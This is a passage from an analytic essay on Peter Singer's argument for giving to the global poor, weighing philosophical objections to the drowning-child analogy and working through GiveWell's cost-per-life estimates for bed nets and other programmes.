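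The defibrillator example does little to show that someone may refuse a good chance of saving a life merely because she won't know whose life it is, since carrying a defibrillator may just be a poor use of money.

Fiona Woollard combines several of these factors. She argues that people must make substantial sacrifices in emergencies that involve them personally, whether because they are close by, because nobody else can help or because they meet the victim. In *Rescue and personal involvement*, Pummer and Crisp reply that her examples also differ in other respects, and that none of the three factors seems to matter in this way once the examples are more precise.

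### Emergencies and lasting poverty

A drowning is over quickly, but extreme poverty lasts for years. Aksel Sterri and Ole Martin Moen explain the duty to rescue as a kind of informal insurance. Everyone risks having an emergency, so everyone gains from a practice in which whoever is nearby helps. Chronic need in other countries falls outside this scheme, because people gain nothing from insuring distant poor people who are unlikely ever to rescue them. This would explain why most people treat rescuing a drowning child as a stricter duty than relieving poverty, without assuming that they are confused.

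Chappell replies that a scheme of mutual benefit leaves out everyone who can't return the favour, including infants and people with severe disabilities, yet you must obviously rescue a drowning paraplegic who could never do the same for you. Chappell also argues that the insurance account gives the wrong reason for helping. Imagine robots that care only about collecting paperclips, sometimes drop them in puddles, and would free people from railway tracks in return for having their paperclips fetched. On the insurance account, you would have the same reason to rescue a child as to fetch a robot's paperclip.

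Both replies are good, but they don't address another difference between emergencies and poverty. Emergencies are rare, so always helping in them requires little, while always relieving poverty could take over a person's life. That is a reason to limit the total a person must give, but hardly a reason to think that one poor child's death matters less. For the parents of the boy in Ghana who died of measles, his illness was an emergency.

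Some critics also object that the comparison with a drowning child misrepresents poverty. In *Against shallow ponds*, Wisor argues that philosophers should abandon the example because it hides morally important features of the real world and can harm efforts against poverty. Bas van der Vossen and Jason Brennan, in a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, say that the world's poor can swim for themselves and don't need noble Westerners to pull them out. They blame governments for getting in the way. Their point is fair for adults who could earn far more if they could trade or move freely, and it is a good argument for letting them do so, but it has little bearing on a two-year-old with malaria.

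### Wading in and paying someone else

The passer-by pulls the child out herself, but a donor has to trust other people with her money, and they may steal or waste it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ethics and Absolute Poverty* (2021) answers that some groups now check which agencies have a proven record, and that you would still wade in if you had only a 75 per cent chance of saving the child. This reply addresses ordinary uncertainty but not side effects, which hardly arise at the pond. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) reports the philosopher Leif Wenar's complaint that giving at a distance predictably benefits people with careers in aid and distorts local incentives and power, while its effect on the people who suffer most is unclear. If a particular charity does such harm, the third premise fails for that charity.

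Nefsky and Tenenbaum argue that rescuing the drowning child differs decisively from giving to charity because the passer-by clearly makes the difference between life and death, while a single gift almost certainly doesn't. Their example is a $100 gift to Doctors Without Borders after an earthquake in Turkey. The gift helps a collective effort, but the organisation plans around the budget it expects and doesn't wait for that gift before it starts work. They conclude that it isn't wrong to pass up any one chance to give, though it is wrong never to give, and that the duty to give enough over time "might even be quite demanding".

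The usual answer to the objection that a single gift makes no difference is that a small chance of a large effect can be worth as much as a small effect that is certain. Suppose a charity orders bed nets in lots of 100,000. At Singer's figure of $200 for 100 nets, a lot costs $200,000 and protects about 180,000 people. A $200 gift will usually change nothing, but it has about one chance in a thousand of completing an order. On average, then, it protects 180 people, as many as 100 nets would protect.

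Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that a gift also has a remote chance of doing harm. A fundraiser who meets her quota early because of your gift might go home and miss a much larger donor. They see no reason to think the good possibilities more likely than the bad. But the good ones must be more likely for giving in general, because otherwise a charity would expect to do no more good with a large income than with a small one. The objection could hold for an earthquake appeal that has already raised all it can use. A gift to a charity that still has nets to buy is surely more likely to do good than harm, so the objection is weakest against the kind of charity Singer recommends.

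### Owing strangers nothing

All these comparisons assume that the passer-by has to save the child, which a few people deny. Davis (2024), in a Georgetown law journal, thinks that we owe strangers nothing, though he says that if we do owe them something, the duty is most likely a demanding one. He regards people who give a great deal as moral heroes. In a debate on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan suggests that the rescuer may also be going beyond the call of duty, and notes that Anglo-American law has for centuries not required people to help strangers. Matt Zwolinski, a libertarian philosopher, replies that someone who walked past without a very good excuse would be acting quite wrongly. He seems right, and the law doesn't count against him, since many legal acts are wrong.

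Jan Narveson, the Canadian libertarian whom Singer answers in his third chapter, titled a 2003 article "We Don't Owe Them a Thing!", though he thinks it good to help the distant poor. Lucy, a student at a wealthy school near Boston whose class read Singer's 1999 article, gives a simpler version of the view, that people who work for their money have a right to spend it on themselves.

Singer replies that having a right to do something means others may not force you to do otherwise, but it doesn't settle whether you ought to do it. You may have a right to go surfing all weekend and still be wrong not to visit your sick mother. This answers Lucy, since the basic argument is about what people should do with their money, not about taking it from them, but it doesn't answer Narveson, who denies the duty itself. Singer's reply to him is that a consistent libertarian would have to abolish state support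 for sick, disabled and unemployed people, which few would accept. That shows the view is unpopular, but the pond example is a better argument, because anyone who denies all duties to strangers has to excuse the man who watches the child drown.

The philosophical and religious writers Singer cites are most useful to him against the idea that earned money is simply one's own. Aquinas held that a person in extreme need who secretly takes another's property is not, properly speaking, stealing, because the need makes the property his own. John Locke, whom many defenders of private property draw on, wrote that charity gives people who cannot survive any other way a title to enough of others' surplus to escape extreme need. Both claims go further than Singer's in one respect, because they imply that the rich have no full right to keep their surplus, while Singer's argument works even if they do.

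Love of All Wisdom's *Of drowning children near and far I* (2015) compares Singer's drowning child with Mencius's earlier image of a child in danger. Mencius used his image to show that everyone naturally feels alarm and compassion on seeing such a child, without any thought of gain. Singer needs a stronger claim, that people ought to act even when the child is out of sight and they feel nothing.

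### Harm and compensation

Singer also replies that if rich countries have helped to cause the suffering of the poor, they owe compensation. Narveson accepts a duty to make up for harm, so even he can't dismiss this reply on principle. Singer's example is a young man from a fishing village in Senegal whose father and grandfather were fishermen. Industrial fleets from Europe, China and Russia had stripped the waters of fish, and after six years of catching barely enough to pay for fuel, he set out for the Canary Islands in a canoe. Singer makes the same argument about greenhouse gases. Rich countries have emitted far more than their share, and the resulting droughts, floods and rising seas fall hardest on people who emitted very little.

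A duty to compensate may be stricter than a duty to rescue, since few people think that paying for damage is optional. But compensation depends on who caused the harm and how much they caused, while the sacrifice principle depends only on what people can prevent and what they would have to sacrifice to prevent it. The fisherman has a claim against the fleets, the governments that licensed them and perhaps the people who bought the fish, and a gift of bed nets to a family in Uganda wouldn't settle it. Responsibility for emissions is spread more widely, but an affluent person who produced very little carbon would owe very little in compensation, however much money she had to spare.

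## How far the giving must go

Under the basic argument, a donor can't give a fixed amount and be done, as someone who owes compensation can. After every $200, Singer's donor has to ask whether giving another $200 would mean sacrificing anything nearly as important as what the gift would prevent. Her earlier gifts affect the answer only by leaving her poorer. On $60,000 a year, she could answer no 200 times and give away $40,000 without any one gift seeming like a large sacrifice at the time.

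Singer's example of a stopping point in *The Life You Can Save* is a parent who has given so much that she can no longer afford an adequate education for her children. In the 2009 edition, which Timmerman quotes, the parent compares her loss with a child's life. In 2019 Singer changed the comparison to preventing malaria. Most people who catch malaria survive, so a smaller loss now excuses her from giving more, and Singer asks slightly less in the revised book.

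Singer's 1972 essay goes further. He thought the strong version of his principle requires people to give until they reach the level of marginal utility, where another gift would cause as much suffering to the giver or her dependents as it would relieve. He accepted that this would leave her living very much like a Bengali refugee. The moderate version may require less, since it excuses people from giving up anything morally significant, and sinking to a refugee's standard of living surely involves that. Singer didn't work out how much less, saying only that people would have to give enough for the consumer society to slow down and perhaps disappear.

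Singer has since described the limit differently. In *Back Talk*, an interview for The Nation about the book, Smallwood asked him how a person knows when to stop giving, which he called "the most difficult question". He said his original argument implied that a person should keep giving until they spent nothing on luxuries, and that he still saw its appeal. But someone who has given up every luxury may still have a warm flat and a good doctor, so this limit is far less demanding than giving to the level of marginal utility.

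### What a dollar is worth to different people

Marginal utility, the gain or loss in well-being from one more or one fewer unit of money, falls as people get richer. An extra $1,000 could let a very poor family eat every day, while a well-paid lawyer might not notice it. So moving money from rich to poor can do far more good than harm, but the advantage shrinks as the giver becomes poorer.

A worked example illustrates how fast it shrinks. The example assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of a person's yearly consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether it is from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. It also assumes that the whole gift reaches the recipient and that a dollar buys the same for the giver and the recipient.

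The recipient lives on $1,000 a year, a little under the World Bank's line of $3 a day, and receives $1,000. Her consumption doubles, so she gains ln 2, or 0.693. A donor on $60,000 drops to $59,000 and loses ln(60,000/59,000), or 0.0168. Her gain is about 41 times the donor's loss. The table repeats the calculation for poorer donors. Its last column uses a steeper curve, on which each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter instead of a half.

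| Donor's yearly consumption | Recipient's gain as a multiple of donor's loss (logarithm) | The same on the steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 41 | 1,770 |
| $10,000 | 6.6 | 45 |
| $4,000 | 2.4 | 6 |
| $2,000 | 1 | 1 |

A donor with $2,000 who gave $1,000 to someone with $1,000 would change places with the recipient. Under the strong version, then, a donor who starts the year with $60,000 makes 58 of these gifts and stops at $2,000. If she gave $100 at a time, she would stop at $1,100, and smaller gifts would bring her even closer to $1,000, so Singer's remark about the refugee was not an exaggeration.

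The book leaves the reader to decide how large a loss must be to count as "nearly as important". The donor's loss reaches half of the recipient's gain when the donor is down to about $3,400, and a tenth of it at about $15,000. Hardly anyone would call a tenth "nearly as important", but even that lenient standard would require her to give away three quarters of her income.

The steeper curve doesn't change where the strong version stops, since having the giver and recipient trade places achieves nothing on any curve. But it lowers the other stopping points. The lenient reader would now have to give until she was down to $5,000 for her loss to reach a tenth of the gain.

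A curve can't show where the moderate version lets a donor stop, because the stopping point depends only on whether her loss is significant, however much good the gift does. Suppose the smallest significant loss is a twentieth of what she consumes. If she gives $1,000 at a time, she may stop once her consumption falls to $20,000. If she gives $100 at a time, she has to continue until it falls to $2,000, because until then no single gift takes a twentieth. The moderate version is therefore moderate only for a donor who may add up her gifts and judge the total. Singer mentioned that someone might count reducing her family to a refugee's level as a significant harm, though he declined to discuss whether it is one. Anyone who takes that view is judging the total, since no single gift reduces a family that far.

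The example measures only consumption. A charity that prevents deaths may do much more good than a cash gift, or less, depending on its cost per life saved.

### Giving that reduces later giving

A donor in Chicago who earned $60,000 a year and tried to live on $2,000 would soon lose her home and then her job, after giving $58,000 once. If she kept $20,000 a year and worked for another 30 years, she could give $1.2 million. So a person who wants to prevent as much suffering as she can has good reason to stop well short of the level of marginal utility in any particular year. Singer made a similar allowance in 1972, when he noted that although his argument implies people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, anyone who wears herself out will be less effective.

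In *So How Much Should I Give?*, a guide for philosophy teachers, Peter Murphy (2014) gives the example of a student who donates her tuition money. She saves lives now, but without a degree she will probably earn far less and save fewer lives in the end. Murphy therefore considers a principle under which affluent people must give in whatever way lifts the most people out of extreme poverty over the giver's lifetime.

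This lets the student stay at university, but it hardly relaxes the demand, because the principle allows only spending that pays for itself in later donations. On a stricter reading, someone who could have been a highly paid executive but chose to teach in a school must give as much as the executive would have, which she can't do on a teacher's salary. She may buy her child a birthday present only if a happier home helps her earn more, and then only the cheapest present that has this effect.

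Students also tell Murphy that people are entitled to keep some money in case of misfortune. He compares such a person to a ship's passenger who has the only lifejacket within reach of a drowning man. She seems entitled to keep it if her own ship is likely to sink, but much less so if the ship is sound. By this test, a donor at the edge of poverty may keep some savings, since almost everyone falls ill or loses a job at some point, but a donor with a secure pension and health insurance has a much weaker excuse.

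Gaetano Cipriano, who owns an engineering and construction firm in New Jersey, made the point about future earnings to Singer. "Cash is the seed corn of capitalism," he said, and giving away more of it would be "cutting my own throat". When he first wrote to Singer, his firm had assets of around $80 million. He lived modestly, with an old Ford and no second home, and put his profits back into the business. Giving more would have meant less growth, fewer or worse-paid jobs, and less to give if he later decided to give more.

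Singer grants that someone like Cipriano does a lot of good. But most of that good goes to employees and customers in a rich country, where, by the marginal utility argument, an extra dollar does much less than it would in Uganda. The seed corn defence also covers only the money Cipriano reinvests. When Singer contacted him again twelve years later, Cipriano had more than doubled his assets and spent $500,000 on a squash court. At Singer's estimate of $2,041 per malaria death averted, that money would have prevented about 245 deaths.

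### Giving now or later

Keeping capital in order to earn more helps others only if the money is eventually given away. In *The Life You Can Save*, Singer contrasts Cipriano, who plans to pass his firm to his children, with the investor Warren Buffett, who had given $31 billion to the Gates Foundation by the time of the revised edition. If Buffett had given away his first million, he would not have had the capital to earn the rest. Singer urges anyone with Buffett's skill to keep the money until late in life and then give most of it away. He thinks that people with more ordinary talents may do more good by giving sooner.

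Singer supports this by citing Claude Rosenberg, who founded an investment firm and later wrote about philanthropy. Rosenberg argued that social problems grow when people neglect them, and that the cost of fixing them rises much faster than investments do. Singer admits that this claim is hard to prove or disprove, but he thinks that if it holds for poverty in the United States, it is even more likely to hold in poor countries, where a small sum can bring a high percentage return.

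Even people with no talent for investing may have a reason to give later. Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, starts from the widely held view that future lives count as much as present ones. He adds that easily preventable deaths will continue for some time, that preventing them will get cheaper, and that money in a bank earns interest. It seems to follow that people should let some die now to save more later. At a return of 5 per cent above inflation, $1,000 becomes about $4,300 in 30 years, which would save over four times as many lives if the cost per life stayed the same.

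Moller aims to explain this argument for waiting, not to vindicate it. One objection is that anyone who accepts it would have to delay for ever, but a will that pays out in a thousand years may never help anybody, and in a few centuries there may be no such deaths left to prevent. A more serious objection is that people who survive today work, raise children and make their countries richer, so good done now grows too. Moller thinks this effect is hard to measure and the gains from waiting could still be larger.

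His assumption about costs is the doubtful one. Vaccines and nets may well get cheaper, but as child deaths fall, the remaining ones are likely to be harder to prevent. If the cost of saving a life rose by more than 5 per cent a year, the donor in the example would do better to give at once. Nobody can be sure of such figures decades ahead, and a donor who waits also has to trust herself to give later.

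Even if Moller is right, affluent people can spend little more on themselves. He imagines someone who buys a mansion that is rising in value, lives in it for 30 years and leaves the proceeds to charity. But she could rent out the mansion, live in a small flat and leave the rent to charity as well. The sacrifice principle would require her to do that unless living in the mansion were nearly as important as the lives the rent could save.

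### If everyone gave

The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that if you gave every penny you had to the poor of Africa, there would be "no economy" and no way to generate new wealth or help anybody. Singer replies that this depends on who "you" are. If one reader gave everything, the effect on the national economy would be negligible. If all Americans did, they would ruin it, but there is no sign of that happening and he doesn't advocate it. If nearly everyone gave, nobody would need to give very much.

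Murphy's students often raise the same worry, and he asks them to imagine that everyone decided to become a plumber tomorrow. That would be a disaster too, but it hardly shows that anything is wrong with becoming a plumber.

Singer discussed a remaining puzzle in 1972. If each person ought to give a great deal because others give little, and everyone does so, the relief fund will receive more than it can use and some of the sacrifice will be wasted. He answered that this can happen only if people all give at about the same time without expecting one another to. Those who give later can see how much is still needed, and owe no more than that.

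The worked example gives the same result. Once earlier gifts have raised every recipient from $1,000 to $2,000, another $1,000 increases a recipient's consumption by only half, and a donor on $3,000 who gave it would swap places with the recipient. All donors may therefore stop giving sooner.

Singer did accept one limit for whole economies. If a country gave away 40 per cent of its national product, he wrote, it might slow its economy so much that it gave less in total than if it had given 25 per cent of a larger product. The economy would have to be more than 37.5 per cent smaller than it would be if the country gave 25 per cent. He called the matter academic, since Western countries generally thought 1 per cent an acceptable level of aid.

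### Lisa and the ponds

None of these limits lets a donor stop just because she is tired of giving, but Timmerman argues that she may sometimes stop anyway. Readers who judge that the passer-by must save the child assume that he almost never faces such emergencies. Someone with money to spare can save a life at any point in her own, so Timmerman invents a case in which the chance to save a life is also always present.

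Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes, and will continue until she goes in person to the bank, which is just across the street. On her way she comes to hundreds of shallow ponds with a small child drowning in each. Pulling a child out takes about five minutes, so every rescue costs her about $200. When she enters the bank, all the children still in the water drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life. Lisa has no family or other dependents.

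Under the sacrifice principle, she must keep rescuing children until she has little more than a cheap place to live and healthy food, and she is never allowed to rebuild her life, because she faces the same choice every day. Timmerman finds it plausible that on at least one day in, say, 80 years, she may go to the bank early and keep enough money for an evening at the theatre. The principle forbids this because a play isn't nearly as important as a child's life, so if she may go even once, the principle is false.

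Timmerman expects some utilitarians to insist that Lisa may not, and he doesn't try to persuade them. He is disputing Singer's claim that ordinary readers already accept the principle. Singer also distrusts intuitions about particular cases, but he can't easily use that against Lisa, because anyone who rejects the judgment about her for that reason must also reject the judgment about the pond. Singer could still say, as Timmerman acknowledges in a note, that the principle seems right when considered by itself. This defence is weaker than it sounds, since people may well change their minds about the principle when they see what it requires of Lisa.

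A better reply is that Lisa does wrong by going to the theatre but that nobody should blame her. People who picture her exhaustion may be confusing the two judgments. This reply is hard to refute, but it would be more convincing if people felt on reflection that she ought to have stayed at the ponds. Many won't feel that way.

Timmerman asks more of affluent readers than his title, *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, suggests. He thinks Lisa must rescue a great many children, and that people in rich countries owe aid agencies whatever they would have to sacrifice in her place. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year and rescues one child a week, at a cost of $200 each time, going straight to the bank on the other six days. She loses $10,400 a year, about 17 per cent of her income. Most people who imagine her walking past the ponds six days a week will think she should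 do more. The comparison makes real donations look more effective than they are, because $200 saves a child at the ponds but is only about a tenth of what Singer estimates it costs to save a life from malaria. Even so, a person who accepts Timmerman's rule probably has to give far more than almost anyone does.

### One gift at a time, or all of them together

Garrett Cullity (1995), in *Moral character and the iteration problem*, had already described the disagreement behind Lisa's case. He starts with someone who is plainly callous because she can't be bothered to spend a few minutes saving a person dying in front of her. Then he supposes that she faces an enormous number of dying people and could save each one in a few minutes.

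On what he calls the iterative approach, she must do for each person what she would have to do if that person were the only one in need, no matter what she has already done for others. She may stop only when saving one more would itself be a large sacrifice, as it eventually will be when she has almost no time left for anything else. On the aggregative approach, she may look at the need as a whole and decide how much she can reasonably give up for all of it. Once she has given that much, it isn't callous to stop, even if saving the next person would take only a very small sacrifice.

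Singer's test is iterative, since it considers each further $200 separately, while Timmerman's judgment about the theatre is aggregative, since it considers the total sacrifice. Cullity thought in 1995 that most people lean towards the aggregative approach, and he took this as some evidence for it. He added that a person must also stop for the right reason. A racist who has saved many people and then refuses to save the next one because he is black is still callous, even if she has already sacrificed enough to be allowed to stop.

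In his 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Cullity made a strong case against adding up past sacrifices before finally rejecting it. Koltonski quotes the main argument in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*. A kind person's reason to save someone is that he needs help, and it is hard to see how her past rescues bear on that. The "thousand-and-first person" needs help as badly as the first. According to Brand-Ballard's review, also titled *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Cullity objects that the usual case for adding up sacrifices lumps all the needy together and ignores that they are separate people.

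The aggregative approach has another awkward result. Suppose a woman has reached the limit of what anyone could reasonably ask by giving away half her income for 20 years. She may then apparently walk past a drowning child to keep her shoes clean, which hardly anyone believes. A defender of the approach could say that the limit applies to donations and not to emergencies in front of her. But he would then have to explain why a child in front of her has a stronger claim than a child with malaria, and attempts to do so have mostly failed.

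The iterative approach also has a problem, because it compares one gift with one life and so treats each sacrifice as small, even though the sacrifices add up over the donor's life. Giving up one evening with friends matters little compared with a child's survival, but giving up every such evening is a very large loss, and she can reach that point without any single gift taking more than one evening from her. A defender of the approach can reply that each evening matters more as she has fewer of them, so she may stop before she has none. How soon she may stop depends on how much a rare evening is worth compared with a life, and most people would have to admit that it is worth far less.

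Cullity imagines a world in which, everywhere he goes, he meets people he could save with little sacrifice. He finds it more attractive to say that he could spend his mornings saving lives and his afternoons having a life of his own. He bases his limit on giving on what makes anyone's life worth helping, and that limit would allow him to keep the afternoons for himself.

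## What a donation buys

Unlike Cullity's rescuer, a donor can't see the people she saves, so she has to rely on someone else's estimate of what her money did. If the estimate is badly wrong, so is the third premise of the basic argument, that she can prevent suffering and death without sacrificing anything nearly as important.

In The Life You Can Save, Singer relies mainly on GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a few of them. GiveWell grew out of a group of young analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater who wanted to donate part of their pay in 2006 and asked charities what a large gift would achieve. Most sent brochures, and the analysts gradually realized that the charities didn't know. Two of the analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit to work on the question full-time and offered grants to charities that could show results. Of the 59 charities that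 applied for grants to save lives in Africa, only 16 supplied adequate information.

Some rating services scored charities largely on how little they spent on administration. Singer thinks this is the wrong test, since a charity that sacks its experts will have lower overheads but may then fund projects that fail. He would judge charities by what each dollar achieves, which varies enormously even among honest ones. Training a guide dog and matching it with a blind person in the United States costs about $50,000. Singer says the same money would pay for at least 1,000 operations to restore sight, but that assumes the lowest price, $50 each. At $100, the top of the range he gives later in the chapter, it would pay for 500.

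### From a cheap net to a life saved

The charity ChildFund told visitors to its website that a mosquito net cost $11 and that giving one saved a life. Singer points out that most children who receive a net would have survived without it. The cost per life saved therefore depends on how many nets it takes to prevent one death.

GiveWell did this for Nigeria before recommending, in December 2024, a $96 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys insecticide-treated nets. The inputs below are from GiveWell's report on the grant, *Against Malaria Foundation*.

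| Step | GiveWell's estimate | Result of spending $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $20.20 | 49,500 children |
| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,500 additional children |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | 46,000 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.68% | 315 expected deaths |
| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | 170 deaths prevented |

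A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver, but reaching each young child costs about $20 because some people don't use their nets, and adults and older children sleep under many of the others. Clinics already give out nets at antenatal and vaccination visits, so some children would have had one without the campaign. Nets also tear, and their insecticide wears off. Singer writes that a net protects people for up to three years, but GiveWell counts only 1.2 years of effective protection in Nigeria.

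The death rate from malaria is hard to establish because countries with a lot of malaria have poor records of causes of death. GiveWell combines international estimates with surveys, adjusts them for the areas that will get the nets, and adds deaths that malaria causes indirectly by making people more vulnerable to other diseases. It relies on trials to estimate the effect of the nets, and concludes that full, effective coverage cuts malaria deaths among children under five by 68 per cent, though it uses 55 per cent for Nigeria.

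Counting only children under five, the cost is about $5,900 per death prevented. But nets also protect older people, and across the four countries in the grant, GiveWell expects to prevent ten deaths among older children and adults for every 17 among children under five. Including those deaths lowers the cost to about $3,700. GiveWell then reduces its estimate of the benefit by 4 per cent for factors specific to the charity and by 15 per cent because other funders might have paid for some of the nets. These rounded figures give about $4,500 per life saved, close to the $4,300 that GiveWell published. GiveWell made its estimate before the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, which changed what other funders were likely to pay for.

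The deduction for other funders can be much larger. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its biggest grant so far, $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) counts only 46 million of those nets as additional, because without the grant the Global Fund, the main international funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets there. Now it will spend that money on delivery alone. GiveWell still expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each.

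### The book's prices and today's

Singer's figures date from 2019. GiveWell's current figures are averages for grants it made from 2022 to 2024. They appear in GiveWell (2021), a page it updated in November 2025. GiveWell rounds the cost of saving a life up to the nearest $500.

| Programme | Singer, cost per item | Singer, cost per life | GiveWell, cost per item | GiveWell, cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
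| Bed nets | $2 per net | $3,000–$5,000 | $6 per net | $5,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $3.40 per child | $2,041 | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Vitamin A supplements | under $1 per supplement | none given | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Payments to parents for vaccinating infants | none given | none given | $146 per infant | $4,500 |

Singer's $2 covers only the net, because sponsors paid the foundation's other costs, whereas GiveWell counts delivery costs no matter who pays them. The rise in the cost per life is also partly real. GiveWell thinks its top programmes have probably become less cost-effective and expects this to continue, since it funds the best opportunities first.

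The chapter 2 example, in which $200 buys 100 nets, therefore looks too generous. At $6 per net, the donor would get 33. In an older example from Guinea, GiveWell (2021) estimated that people used 79 per cent of the nets and that each net in use covered 1.8 people. On those figures, her gift protects about 47 people. At today's cost of saving a life with nets, her chance of saving one is about one in 27. Singer's figure of $2,041 per life saved would make it about one in ten, but that figure is for the seasonal medicine that another charity, Malaria Consortium, provides.

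Singer's remark that a few small savings would save another child seems to be left over from the 2009 edition. That edition discussed the economist Jeffrey Sachs's estimate that 100 bed nets, at $10 each, would save one child a year for five years, or $200 per life. Singer warned that the figure ignored nets that people never used. GiveWell (2017) quotes the passage, with his permission, in a page on misleading claims about cost. GiveWell's own early estimate, in *What a “life saved” means*, was also low, at around $1,000.

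These corrections barely weaken the third premise. The donor on $60,000 a year would have to give $5,500 to save a life, about 9 per cent of her income. That might mean going without a holiday and keeping an old car for longer, and hardly anyone would say these sacrifices matter nearly as much as a child's life.

GiveWell counts doubling one person's consumption for a year as one unit of benefit, and preventing a young child's death from malaria as 116 (*Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention*, 2024). At $5,500 per life saved, $1,000 buys about 21 units, compared with one for the $1,000 cash gift in the worked example of marginal utility. On the same logarithmic curve, a donor on $60,000 who gives $1,000 for nets does about 870 times as much good as she loses. A donor with only $2,000 left would still do 21 times as much good as she lost. So the strong version of Singer's principle would require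 a donor to keep giving until she had less than she needs to survive, unless saving a life cost many times more. The value of 116 is a judgment, though GiveWell bases it partly on a survey of people like those its programmes reach, and halving it would change little.

The higher price does more to weaken the pond example's support for the second premise. If the passer-by's shoes cost $200, a donor pays for about 27 pairs per life. A reader who thinks people must make only small sacrifices to save a life can agree that the passer-by must save the child and still refuse to give $5,500. Singer can answer that nobody has to pay it all at once, but a donor who has paid for one life has still sacrificed much more than the passer-by.

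Singer also overstates the contrast with rich countries. He cites a 1995 study that put the median cost of saving a life in the United States at $2.2 million, and government agencies that valued an American life at $9.4 million and $10 million. He writes that the charities he recommends are thousands of times better value on all these figures. At his price, saving a life with nets was 440 to 730 times cheaper than the study's median. At today's price it is 400 times cheaper, which is still an enormous difference.

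### How wrong the estimates could be

GiveWell tells donors not to take its estimates literally. In 2011 it checked a published estimate from a widely used reference work on disease control and found errors that made the figure wrong by a factor of about 100. It has since done its own calculations, but it still has to guess at some inputs, and it asks its staff how unsure they are about each one.

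GiveWell's staff's best guess for the malaria death rate in Nigeria is 0.68 per cent. They think there is about one chance in four that the true rate is below 0.34 per cent and one in four that it is above 1.02 per cent. If everything else in the calculation were right, a rate of 0.34 per cent would raise the cost per life saved from $4,300 to about $8,600, and a rate of 1.02 per cent would lower it to about $2,900. Uncertainty about the death rate alone therefore matters more than the difference between GiveWell's four top charities.

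The cost of saving a life also varies by location. Two grants for the seasonal medicine, made in March 2024, came to around $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo. For vitamin A, GiveWell cited a range of $1,000 to $8,500 in a podcast episode.

Treatments may also work better in trials than in practice. The seasonal medicine reduced malaria cases by about 75 per cent in trials, but by only about 25 to 55 per cent in a large study of ordinary campaigns. GiveWell still trusts the trials more, but says it doesn't know why the results differ. It also worries that the parasites will become resistant to the drugs, and that it has rarely checked whether its past grants achieved what it predicted.

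GiveWell checked the effect of nets in Congo using a national survey from 2023–24 that recorded which children had died. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, children born in the year after a net campaign had 16 per cent lower mortality than those born just before it, after allowing for the general decline in child deaths. GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the plausible results ranged from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so the difference could be due to chance. A test that pooled all the children born after campaigns gave stronger evidence of a benefit. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

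The remaining large uncertainty is how much other funders would pay without GiveWell. For the seasonal medicine in Burkina Faso, GiveWell lowered its estimate by 43 per cent because other funders might have paid, and its staff thought the right reduction could easily be from 23 to 64 per cent. Funders may also come to expect GiveWell's money and budget less of their own. The Congo grant makes this more likely, since GiveWell is now paying for roughly two thirds of the country's net campaigns.

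### What the next dollar adds

An average cost per life can mislead a donor about what her own gift achieves. GiveWell moves its pooled money to wherever it sees the greatest need, so if she gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell would have paid for anyway, it can spend $50 more on nets. In effect she pays for the last programme GiveWell can afford, which is usually less cost-effective than the first. In GiveWell's invented example, the first $1 million buys nets for the areas with the most malaria and saves a life for every $5,000, while the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves a life for every $8,000.

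In July 2026 the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* that it was raising its commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. With that much money available, other donors are less likely to be needed for the cheapest opportunities. When GiveWell approved the Congo grant, it rated the grant 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but it would fund any programme rated at six times or more. A programme that only just qualified, with the same mix of benefits, would cost about $11,000 per life. This calculation is rough, but $11,000 is probably a safer figure for a cautious donor than $3,500.

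More donations for bed nets are still needed. The Against Malaria Foundation says that full bed-net coverage in 20 countries needs at least $1 billion a year and that the funding gap is still large.

### Adding up the gifts

In his October 2026 defence of effective altruism, the movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, Singer writes that its members have directed $1.4 billion to charities that are expected to save over 340,000 lives. GiveWell, which he links to, gives both figures. But the $1.4 billion is only the part of a $2.6 billion total that went to GiveWell's current top charities, and the money came from more than 150,000 donors, whether or not they belonged to the movement.

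His figures are also out of date. GiveWell (2019), updated in October 2026, puts the total at more than $3.5 billion by September 2026. GiveWell expects the money it directed from 2009 through 2025 to prevent over 430,000 deaths. Dividing $3.5 billion by 430,000 would give a misleading cost of over $8,000 per life, because the $3.5 billion includes money from 2026 and grants for research and for programmes that mainly raise incomes. The 430,000 figure is a sum of estimates like the one for Nigeria, not a count of survivors, and some of the nets and medicines have yet to reach anyone.

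The next table applies GiveWell's range of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved to the donor who earns $60,000 a year. It assumes that she works for 40 years and that her income and the cost of saving a life stay constant after adjusting for inflation. The percentages are only examples, since the share of income Singer recommends that the public give rises with income.

| Share of income | Gift per year | Lives saved per year | Gifts over 40 years | Lives saved over 40 years |
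|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $600 | 0.11–0.17 | $24,000 | 4–7 |
| 5% | $3,000 | 0.5–0.9 | $120,000 | 22–34 |
| 10% | $6,000 | 1.1–1.7 | $240,000 | 44–69 |

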